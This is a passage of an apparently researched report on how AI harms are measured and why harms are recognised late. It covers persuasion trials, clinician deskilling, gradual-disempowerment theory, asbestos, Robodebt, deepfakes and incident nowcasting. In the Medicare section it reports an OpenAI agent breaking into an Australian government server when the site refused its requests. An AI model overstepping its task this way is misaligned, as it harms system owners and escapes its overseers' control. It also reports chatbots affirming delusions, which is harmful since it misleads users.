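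The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. Earlier work fits this explanation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. It also describes experiments in which tailoring messages to the individual added little.

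For this ability to damage a democracy, voters have to be willing to have the conversation, which people in an experiment have already agreed to do. Their new opinions then have to last until election day and change their votes. The other side also has to lack an equally good chatbot. Suppose a conversation changes the vote of 5 people in 100, and a party gets 2% of a country's 10 million voters to have one. The party gains 10,000 votes, or 0.1% of the total, but if its rival does the same, the net gain may be close to nothing. A gain of 0.1% could decide a close election, yet it would be far too small for an opinion poll to detect. The trials are therefore compatible with either no damage to any election or damage that nobody has noticed.

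Even a measured change in votes would not by itself be damage, because campaigns are supposed to persuade people with facts, and a citizen who changes her mind after reading good evidence governs herself better than before. Claims that are false or selected to mislead do harm collective autonomy, and so does a few companies or governments deciding what millions of people hear. This could leave the public worse informed even if the parties' gains in votes cancelled out.

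Measuring whether persuasive AI damages elections would require a field trial in a real campaign. Researchers would deploy chatbots in some randomly chosen districts, then compare votes and voters' false beliefs there with those in the other districts. Until such a trial or other good evidence from a real election shows damage, persuasive AI is a hazard, as were the deepfakes that people expected to flood the 2024 elections.

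### Doctors who lost skill, and doctors who didn't

Evidence about human judgement is more direct, because researchers can test people with and without AI. The best-known case comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined how doctors at four Polish centres performed without this software after they had become used to it.

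According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the study covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If lost skill caused the fall, the doctors missed adenomas in roughly 39 of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the later period.

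Those patients might not know for years, because an adenoma takes a long time to become a cancer. This delay between exposure to a cause and when its damage appears is called latency, and it means the harm could begin long before any patient fell ill. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could have produced some or all of the fall.

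*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The study measured the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
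|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and some did only a handful of examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 times in the Polish study (interval 0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, so a moderate loss of skill would be consistent with both studies.

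The studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients while they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. But hospitals usually buy a tool intending to keep it. Where AI stays in use, doctors are usually in the same situation as the Polish ones, and they need their own skill when the system fails. A full account would also subtract the harm that the software prevents, as it would for deaths linked to chatbots.

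### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, searched 1.5 million conversations between Claude and consumers for signs that a conversation might weaken a person's grip on reality or control over their own choices. Examples include Claude confirming someone's belief that others were persecuting them, firmly passing moral judgement on a person it knew only from the user's account, and writing a whole message to a partner that the user apparently sent unchanged.

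Severe potential for disempowerment appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. The rate was substantially higher in conversations about relationships or how to live.

Like OpenAI's estimate of suicidal conversations, this figure does not show what effect the conversations had. Someone who sends a message Claude wrote may have agreed with every word, and might have written a crueller one alone. The study therefore measures a hazard precisely but gives little information about how much harm resulted.

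Sharma and colleagues also found that such conversations made up a growing share of the total over time, which wider use alone cannot explain. A growing share comes closer than a rising total to meeting the test for an escalating trend that Mengesha and colleagues proposed. But a change in what people talk about could also explain the increase. Suppose the rate is 0.2 per thousand in conversations about work and 2 per thousand in personal ones. If personal conversations grow from 10% to 30% of the total, the overall rate almost doubles, from 0.38 to 0.74 per thousand, even though Claude's behaviour hasn't changed.

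Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, so training on people's preferences could encourage potentially disempowering behaviour as well as agreement with delusions.

### How gradual harm could become catastrophe

Each of these harms is far smaller than the catastrophes people fear. Three related theories explain how they could nevertheless be its early stages.

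The most general account is Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions weaken a society until a modest shock makes it collapse. Jan Kulveit and co-authors give a more specific mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. For example, a government that depends on taxes from workers has to keep workers reasonably content. If AI does the work, fights the wars and makes the entertainment, institutions no longer need people and can gradually stop serving them, even if no AI system rebels. People who lose power in one area also find it harder to keep power in the others. Two of the co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, later worked on the study of Claude's conversations.

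In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue more modestly that today's AI can make other catastrophes more likely or worse, as smoking does with heart attacks, even if it doesn't cause a catastrophe itself. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust public information would handle a deadly pandemic badly, whatever its cause. They describe their work as a first step and call for estimates of how strong these connections are.

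Harms can worsen each other without growing out of control, depending on how strongly they are linked. Suppose that each unit of damage to jobs causes half a unit of damage to politics, through anger or lost influence, and each unit of political damage causes half a unit of further damage to jobs. One unit of job damage then leads to another quarter of a unit, then a sixteenth, and total job damage levels off at one and a third units. If each link multiplied the damage by 1.2 instead, the first unit would lead to another 1.44 units, then about 2.07, and the damage would keep growing towards catastrophe until something else stopped it.

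The theories share a rough sequence of steps, and the evidence thins out quickly along it.

| Step | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI does tasks that people used to do | Well established |
| People lose jobs, skills or independence as a result | Partial: fewer young workers in exposed jobs, with AI's share disputed; a loss of skill in Poland but no clear loss in Norway |
| People lose bargaining power and political influence | Weak: base pay shows little difference between more and less exposed jobs, and the persuasion trials did not measure influence |
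| Weakened institutions fail to correct the next harm | Not shown |
| The damage becomes irreversible | Not shown, and perhaps recognisable only afterwards |

The later steps distinguish the start of a catastrophe from an ordinary social problem. A society can lose many entry-level jobs and recover. This time would be different if the job losses reduced society's ability to respond to them, and the employment studies were not designed to detect that.

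### Whether the trend will stop

The trend has lasted three years so far and may not continue. Brynjolfsson and colleagues decline to predict that the gap will keep widening, and note that earlier waves of technology ended with more jobs and higher real wages, after painful adjustments. The loss of junior jobs should also eventually slow, because firms that stop training beginners will run short of experienced staff, whose pay will rise until training beginners becomes worthwhile again. This may take a long time, since each firm would rather hire people whom another firm has trained. If Lambert and Schindler are right about the cause, better remote supervision would help sooner. The Norwegian results suggest that skill may also return once people practise without AI.

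Kulveit and his co-authors reply that past corrections came about because workers could strike, voters could remove governments and employers needed staff. Their theory predicts that AI will weaken exactly these forces, so the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide. The reply is coherent, but it depends on the third and fourth steps happening, which is the point in dispute. Kulveit and his co-authors also have to explain why people would not act earlier, while they still have jobs, votes and money.

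People who hold either view could agree on what to watch. If gradual disempowerment is under way, each harm should take longer to correct than the last one of similar size, and the people affected should have less say in the correction. Regulators could record how long each attempted correction takes and how much say those people have, for example when a hospital has its doctors practise without AI again after their detection rates fall, or when a government programme tries to get young people back into occupations exposed to AI.

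## Which harms were recognised late, and why?

AI would not be the first technology to do serious damage before any authority accepted that it was happening. Asbestos killed workers for decades after a British factory inspector described the danger. An Australian welfare program billed people for debts they did not owe for about four years, and in June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government server without anyone there noticing. By contrast, people recognised the harm of sexual deepfakes almost at once, but governments still took years to act.

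People study these four harms because they proved to be real. The cases can help explain how people fail to recognise harms, but they can't show how often warnings are right, because that would also require counting false alarms.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, and manufacturers once used it in products such as insulation, textiles and brakes. Large-scale mining began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust injured workers' lungs and that a medical inspector had found its particles sharp and jagged under the microscope. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, call her report the earliest account of the danger. Women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. Their reports circulated widely among policymakers and politicians, who neither disputed nor acted on them.

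In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said that ten people had been working in his room when he started, and he was the only one still alive. Murray repeated this to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906, but added that he had only the man's word for it and that factories were said to be taking more care over dust. Nobody checked whether the other nine had died, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos textiles, and the French authorities largely ignored his report.

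By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers because they assumed the work was harmful. The British government accepted the harm only in 1930, after two of its inspectors had examined 363 workers. The inspectors found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years and in none of those who had done so for less than four. These figures were probably too low, because the inspectors examined only current workers and missed anyone who had left because of illness.

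Parliament's first asbestos regulations followed in 1931, 33 years after Deane's report. They required factories to control dust in parts of the manufacturing process but did not protect people who used the products, such as insulation workers, who often breathed in more dust. Enforcement was weak, with only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998, which took effect in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report. France had banned asbestos in 1997, and the European Union gave its member states until 2005 to do so.

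### Latency

The harm from asbestos was recognised late partly because the diseases take decades to appear. Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 25 years after someone first breathes asbestos dust. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, takes about 40 years to appear and usually kills within a year after that. A British surgeon died of mesothelioma at 47, after walking through dusty tunnels under a London hospital as a student and trainee between 1966 and 1973.

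Suppose a factory hires 100 people at the start of each year, and its dust gives cancer to one in ten of them, exactly 25 years after they first breathe it. For 25 years nobody gets the cancer, and the factory looks safe. By the time the first ten people fall ill, it has hired 2,500. Even if it closes that day, another 240 of them will get cancer. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories that includes Gee and Greenberg's chapter, describes "pipelines" of consequences that nobody can stop.

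Latency also makes it hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. In 1906 Murray said that conditions had improved since his patient was first exposed, and he may have been right. But it would take decades to find out whether the new conditions were safe, and by then they would have changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". In 1964 researchers suggested, based on a study of workers at a regulated factory in Rochdale, in northern England, that the special dangers of asbestos work might have been "completely eliminated". But too few of those workers had spent 20 years in the cleaner conditions for anyone to know.

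Evidence about AI has a similar problem because developers replace models much faster than researchers can study their effects, as happened with the trial of novices in the virus laboratory. With asbestos, conditions at least became cleaner over time, whereas newer AI models may be safer because they have better safeguards or more dangerous because they are more capable. The risk from current models could therefore be higher or lower than old results suggest.

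### Harm expansion

The known damage from asbestos also kept growing. In 1953 the factory's owner, Turner Brothers, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its Rochdale workers. He found that those exposed for 20 years or more had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress this result, but Doll published it in 1955. Germany had recognised lung cancer from asbestos as grounds for compensation in 1943. Britain did so about 30 years after Doll's study, and only for people who also had asbestosis.

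Mesothelioma was the next disease to be linked to asbestos. In South Africa a local doctor noticed an unusual number of these tumours around the asbestos mines and sent samples to a pathologist, J. C. Wagner. They traced the histories of 47 patients and found that 45 had been near asbestos, including some who had played on waste dumps as children. Wagner and his colleagues published this in 1960. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease, whereas most cases of asbestosis and lung cancer had followed ten years or more of exposure.

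*In conclusion*, the closing chapter of the European Environment Agency's second volume of case histories, uses the term "harm expansion" for the pattern in which researchers find that a hazard causes more kinds of damage than they first thought, and at lower doses. Britain lowered its limits on asbestos dust as evidence of harm grew. In 1969 the government set a limit of 2 million fibres per cubic metre of air, without considering cancer. Julian Peto, who studied asbestos cancers, later told a government inquiry that one worker in ten would still get asbestosis at that level. By 1984 the limit was 500,000 fibres for the most common type of asbestos. In 1986 the World Health Organization's cancer agency concluded that there was no known safe level for any type.

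The same happened with tobacco, lead and radiation, according to the European Environment Agency. These examples come from histories of hazards that regulators underestimated, so they overstate how often early estimates prove too low. The agency has also examined alleged false alarms. Harm expansion is a good reason to expect that a confirmed harm will prove wider than it first appears, but it is not evidence that an unconfirmed harm is real.

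For AI, harm expansion might begin with the reports of people who became suicidal or delusional after weeks of talking to a chatbot. Later studies could find milder damage among people who use chatbots for a few minutes a day, or a level of use below which no harm occurs, though no one has measured such a threshold.

Waiting for certainty about asbestos did harm. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965, when most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, would have prevented 34,000 of the 52,600 cases expected between 1969 and 2030. The Dutch government did not ban asbestos until 1993. The estimate warrants some caution because Greenpeace campaigns against such hazards. Asbestos also prevented fires, and *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, argued in 1967 that it could therefore save more lives than it endangered. Gee and Greenberg reply that the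 journal grossly underestimated the deaths and offered little evidence that asbestos was irreplaceable. Substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, and some American oil refineries had used mineral wool instead in the 1940s.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a program known as Robodebt to claim money back from people who had received welfare. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their income in tax records. Welfare payments depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave only yearly totals. The program divided each total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and treated the result as the person's actual fortnightly income.

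Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$100. A woman works for the first half of the year, earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full benefit. Averaging her A$26,000 income over the year's 26 fortnights assigns A$1,000 to each, including those when she had no work.

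| | Income per fortnight while out of work | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A$0 | A$600 | A$7,800 | A$0 |
| After averaging | A$1,000 | A$150 | A$1,950 | A$5,850 |

Although the tax record is accurate and she has reported everything truthfully, she is told to repay A$5,850. To disprove the debt, she has to find old payslips or bank statements, perhaps from years before. Averaging is reliable only if someone earns about the same every fortnight, and people who move in and out of work do not. Carney (2026) notes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the government departments involved already held data showing that their clients' incomes were unstable.

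The program issued 794,000 false debts to 526,000 people. The government eventually had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, about A$3,300 per person. A settlement in 2025 raised the total to A$2.4 billion. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

Robodebt was simple automation that used no machine learning, and a clerk could have done the arithmetic by hand. Staff had previously treated a mismatch between the two records as a reason to investigate, whereas Robodebt sent the person a notice with no clerk involved and left them to deal with a website. The case is good evidence of how a government can fail to recognise harm from its own software, but it isn't evidence about the abilities of AI.

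Lawyers in the social services department advised in late 2014, before the program began, that averaging did not comply with the law, according to the Royal Commission's report of July 2023. Academic lawyers, including Carney, publicly criticised the program in 2017 and 2018. Carney also sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, and in 2017 he ruled in several cases that a debt calculated by averaging had no legal basis. The government did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so each one helped only the person who had brought the case, and the agency kept sending the same notices to everyone else.

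In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. On 27 November it consented to a Federal Court order that one woman's debt was invalid because no evidence supported it. That was about five years after the internal advice and more than four after the program began. A judge who approved a settlement in 2021 called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration". Dutch courts and parliament were similarly slow to stop the tax authority's false accusations of fraud, which became known as the childcare benefits scandal.

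Latency can't explain any of this delay in recognition, because a person who received a false debt knew it within weeks, and the agency's computers recorded the date of every notice.

### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent had been asked to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the website refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

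Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, used almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had a record of the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past activity by its agents. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident's impact "low" and took the website offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

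| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in, 19 June | OpenAI's internal record, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI's internal record | Email to Services Australia, 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Email | Prime Minister's office, 19 September | 9 days |
| Prime Minister's office | Public announcement, 24 September | 5 days |
| Announcement | Parliamentary hearing, 6 October | 12 days |
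| Hearing | Release of the emails and messages, 23 November | 48 days |

The public therefore learned of the break-in after 97 days, 83 of which had passed before OpenAI wrote to anyone in Australia. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts one more day because it starts from 18 June. That is probably the date in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, while 10 September is the date in Australia.

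Sources differ more seriously about when OpenAI discovered the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives August. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* gives mid-August in one place and July in another. If July is correct, OpenAI knew for at least 41 days before telling the agency. The record of 12 August shows only that OpenAI had discovered the breach by then.

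The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By comparison, a 2024 cyberattack on MediSecure, an Australian electronic prescription service, exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

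The delay in noticing the breach is more worrying than the damage, because patients could have gone just as long without knowing even if the agent had copied their records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the October hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not sent its email.

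Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to give notice even with partial information. His explanation is plausible, since the company was going through an enormous quantity of records and by October had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. But an organisation with an insecure server needs to know about the flaw even before there is a full account of who used it.

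### Sexual deepfakes

In December 2017 the technology site Motherboard reported that an anonymous user of Reddit, a discussion site, was putting actresses' faces onto performers in pornographic videos. Two months later, Reddit banned the forum where people shared these videos. A company able to act had thus accepted that the harm was real when it had barely begun.

National governments moved far more slowly. The United States passed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, seven years and five months after the first report. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and gave them a year to set up a process for this. In early January 2026, before that deadline, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make large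 numbers of sexualised images from ordinary photographs of women and, in some cases, children. X restricted the feature after governments in several countries objected. A European Union ban on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026, nine years after the first report.

By then the tools were easy to obtain. Daily Maverick, a South African news site, cites a 2025 Oxford Internet Institute study that found nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable versions of deepfake models, and 96% of those analysed targeted identifiable women. A government can order a company to change its chatbot, but it can't recall software that thousands of people have copied. Legislators might have limited the spread of these tools in 2018, but by 2026 they could mostly only punish their use.

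There were good reasons for some of the delay. Laws against publishing images have to leave room for satire and journalism, and the people who make deepfakes are often anonymous or live abroad. But several American states faced the same difficulties and had still banned sexual deepfakes by 2020. The Daily Maverick article uses the case to argue that talk of rogue AI distracts from abuse that is already happening. The dates support part of this complaint, since legislators took years to respond to a harm that was already occurring. They don't show that fear of rogue AI caused the delay, because most of the delay came before that fear had reached many legislators.

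### Why recognition came late

The table compares the four cases. For asbestos it covers only asbestosis in Britain, because the cancers had later dates of their own.

| Case | Early warning | Onset | Recognition | Response | Onset to recognition | Warning to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 1898 | By 1898 | 1930 | 1931 | At least 32 years | 33 years |
| Robodebt | Late 2014 | 2015 | November 2019 | November 2019 | About 4 years | About 5 years |
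| Medicare portal | By 12 August 2026, inside OpenAI | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August at OpenAI; 15 September at Services Australia | 15 September 2026 | Up to 54 days; 88 days | At least 34 days |
| Sexual deepfakes | December 2017 | 2017 | February 2018, by Reddit | February 2018 by Reddit; May 2025 in US federal law | A few months | 2 months; 7 years 5 months |

Latency delayed recognition of the asbestos cancers, but it explains less of why harms are recognised late than people tend to assume. Deane could already describe workers' injured lungs in 1898, but the British government took another 32 years to accept the harm. In the other three cases the damage appeared almost immediately. Among the harms people attribute to AI, latency matters most for errors that take years to show, such as a growth missed during a colonoscopy.

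A more general problem is the lack of a baseline for measuring the damage. Deane wrote that she could not get reliable comparative figures on deaths for any one factory. She also saw that every dangerous trade had some healthy old workers, who would mislead visitors because those who had died were not there to be counted. Seventy years later, smoking had made lung cancer so common that a doctor could easily attribute an asbestos worker's tumour to cigarettes. German authorities had accepted the link between asbestos and lung cancer in 1938, when the disease was still rare. Payroll records from before ChatGPT provide a baseline of a kind for young people's employment. Nobody made a comparable record of how well people reasoned or made decisions before they had chatbots, and it is now too late to make one for most people.

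Officials also discounted what victims told them. The 1906 inquiry heard that nine people from one room had died, and nobody checked whether this was true. Under Robodebt, the agency presumed that people owed the money until they proved otherwise. This may be the easiest cause of late recognition to correct, because following up a complaint takes little effort compared with what it can reveal. These cases are also a reason to investigate families' claims that a chatbot contributed to a death, though they don't show that every such claim is true.

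In three of the cases, the party at fault held the best evidence. Irving Selikoff, an American doctor who studied asbestos workers in the 1960s, used a trade union's records because he could not get a manufacturer's. He found asbestosis in 339 of 392 workers with 20 years of exposure. Australia's welfare agency held the data that contradicted its own method, and only OpenAI had a full record of what its agent had done. The same is true of many harms that AI may be causing now. For example, OpenAI based its estimate of suicidal conversations on records that no outsider could read. Sexual deepfakes are the exception. They were recognised within months, partly because victims and journalists could see the images themselves.

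Some warnings reached people who had no reason or no power to act on them. North American insurers protected themselves from asbestos claims in 1918, but British factory inspectors did not act on what the insurers had concluded, and the insurance industry later forgot it. Carney's rulings went to individual claimants. OpenAI's email went to an inbox that also received hoaxes. Such mistakes attract attention because they are embarrassing, but they rarely cause the longest delays. Deane's reports had gone to the right people, and OpenAI's email took only nine of the 97 days before the announcement to get from the inbox to the Prime Minister's office.

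The remaining explanation is that people who could have looked for the harm had reasons not to. Asbestos was cheap because workers and their families bore the cost of the disease, and Turner Brothers' profits reached almost £9 million in 1965. Robodebt was meant to save the Australian government money, so admitting it was unlawful would mean repaying that money. The preface to the European Environment Agency's first volume suggests that a lack of political will mattered even more in the histories it covers than a lack of trusted information. Sexual deepfakes fit that view best, because hardly anyone doubted the harm.

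The Medicare breach fits this explanation less well. By October OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search its records for incidents that would embarrass it, which suggests that it wanted to find them. But it began the search only after the attack on Hugging Face became public, more than a month after its agent entered the Australian server. Australian officials had their own reasons for discretion. On 18 September the welfare agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed.

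## How can harm be estimated before it has been reported?

The public learned of the Medicare break-in after 97 days, so anyone who counted AI incidents in July 2026 would have left it out. Counts for recent months are always too low because of such delays, and they never include harms that nobody reports. Researchers who study epidemics, insurance claims and wildlife have developed methods to estimate what such counts miss. They can also estimate how reassuring it is that a harm has not appeared at all.

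### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database relies on people to send in reports, mostly news articles, which editors check and group into incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found that it held 1,460 incidents in 2026, and that 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of all submissions. Most contributors sent in articles they happened to read, though some also searched for cases. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the editors count any "alleged harm or near harm event". The total therefore includes near misses, which the OECD would class as hazards.

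The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so it may list later coverage as a separate event. By December 2026 it showed about 19,500 incidents and hazards, which the OECD says are probably only a subset of those that occur.

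Both databases rely on the press because official reports are scarce. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found general requirements to report AI incidents only in the laws of the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York. None of these laws requires that the reports be made public.

### What press-based records miss

Before a harm enters either database, someone has to detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record to a person who will publicise it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as an incident. Mengesha and colleagues describe these six steps as a funnel. About 12% of incidents would reach the database if 70% passed each step, and fewer than 2% would if only half did.

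A fatal crash involving a self-driving car passes most of these steps easily. Minor harms often go unreported because no journalist thinks they are worth a story. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies may never disclose technical failures they find during development, and that people may hide their unauthorised use of AI at work or university. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures, notes that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

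Gradual harms fit these records worst, because the databases are built around single events. Paeth and colleagues describe how hard it was to enter the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which nobody knows exactly when the faulty software came into use or when the damage to families ended. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as thousands. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, records each coordinated attack or event once, however many victims it had.

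Trends in these records are also hard to interpret. Reports to the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to TIME, partly because the media paid more attention. But the OECD says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither figure shows whether a given use of AI became more dangerous.

Counts of reported incidents can be misleading, as Mengesha and colleagues show in their study of chatbots and self-harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users. They found two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 concerned individual people, and the rest were safety tests or accounts of a wider pattern. They then used OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use to estimate that there were about 2.4 million such conversations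 in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. These are conversations in which the chatbot responded badly, and most may have led to no injury.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
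| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Fell by almost half |

The database suggests a sixfold increase, whereas the estimates suggest that chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of bad responses grew. The estimates are rough because they assume other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, they put only 59% weight on the conclusion that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew.

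### Correcting for late reports

Nowcasting uses the incomplete reports received so far to estimate how many events have already happened. It requires knowing how long reports usually take to arrive. Let F(d) be the share of incidents that enter the record within d days of happening. If a database holds k incidents that happened d days ago, the estimated true number is k / F(d).

Suppose it is early April and a database has 20 reports of incidents from March. In the past, it had received 40% of a month's reports by this point. The estimated total for March is 20 / 0.4 = 50 incidents, of which 30 have yet to be reported. Repeating the calculation for earlier months changes the apparent trend.

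| Month of incident | Reports so far | Share normally reported by now | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 48 | 96% | 50 |
| February | 40 | 80% | 50 |
| March | 20 | 40% | 50 |

Someone who looked only at the reports would think that incidents had fallen by more than half, when there had been no change.

The estimate for March is much less certain than the one for January. Even if 40% is exactly right, chance affects which incidents surface early, so 20 reports could come from roughly 35 to 70 incidents. The 40% may also be out of date. If a famous lawsuit has made journalists quicker to report such cases, the database might already hold 80% of March's incidents, and the true number would be 25.

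Researchers must also measure past delays using incidents old enough for slow reports to have arrived. If they use only last month's incidents, they will see no delay longer than a month, so they will set F(d) too high and the estimate of harm too low.

Insurers use the same logic. At the end of a year, an insurer owes money for accidents that have happened but nobody has claimed for yet. It sets money aside for these claims, which the industry calls "incurred but not reported". If an insurer has received $4 million in claims for the year, and usually receives half of a year's claims by then, it expects $8 million in total and sets aside $4 million for the claims still to come.

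This works for car accidents because insurers have decades of records on how quickly drivers claim, but it works badly for a new kind of harm with a long latency. In the invented asbestos factory, where cancers take 25 years to appear, an insurer after ten years would have no claims, and the share of claims normally received by then would also be zero, so the calculation would divide zero by zero and give no answer. The insurer would need other evidence, such as an inspection of workers' lungs.

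### Six phases borrowed from epidemics

During an epidemic, health agencies often have to act before they have reliable counts, so they judge which phase the outbreak has reached. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for each type of AI incident.

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody could detect one |
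| Rare occurrence | Incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents continue at a steady, high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work |

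A type of harm can return to an earlier phase if a control stops working. To find the phase, Abraham and colleagues first use nowcasting to correct the counts for reporting delay. They then divide by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Finally, they try to remove the effect of media attention, which can produce more reports without any more harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracked 14 themes in news coverage and found that attention to some grew while attention to others faded.

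Abraham and colleagues tested the method on 75 self-driving car incidents from the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025. The mean reporting delay was 170 days, but the curve they fitted to the delays implies a median of only about 17 days, so a few very late reports account for much of the mean. A correction based on the mean alone would therefore be too large for most incidents and too small for a few.

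The results can be checked against data from California, which requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and disclose their mileage each year. The press-based record hardly rose and fell with these mandatory reports, which suggests that it is not a good guide. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for a delay of up to six months did not produce a statistically significant correlation. A month fell in the same phase in both sources 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

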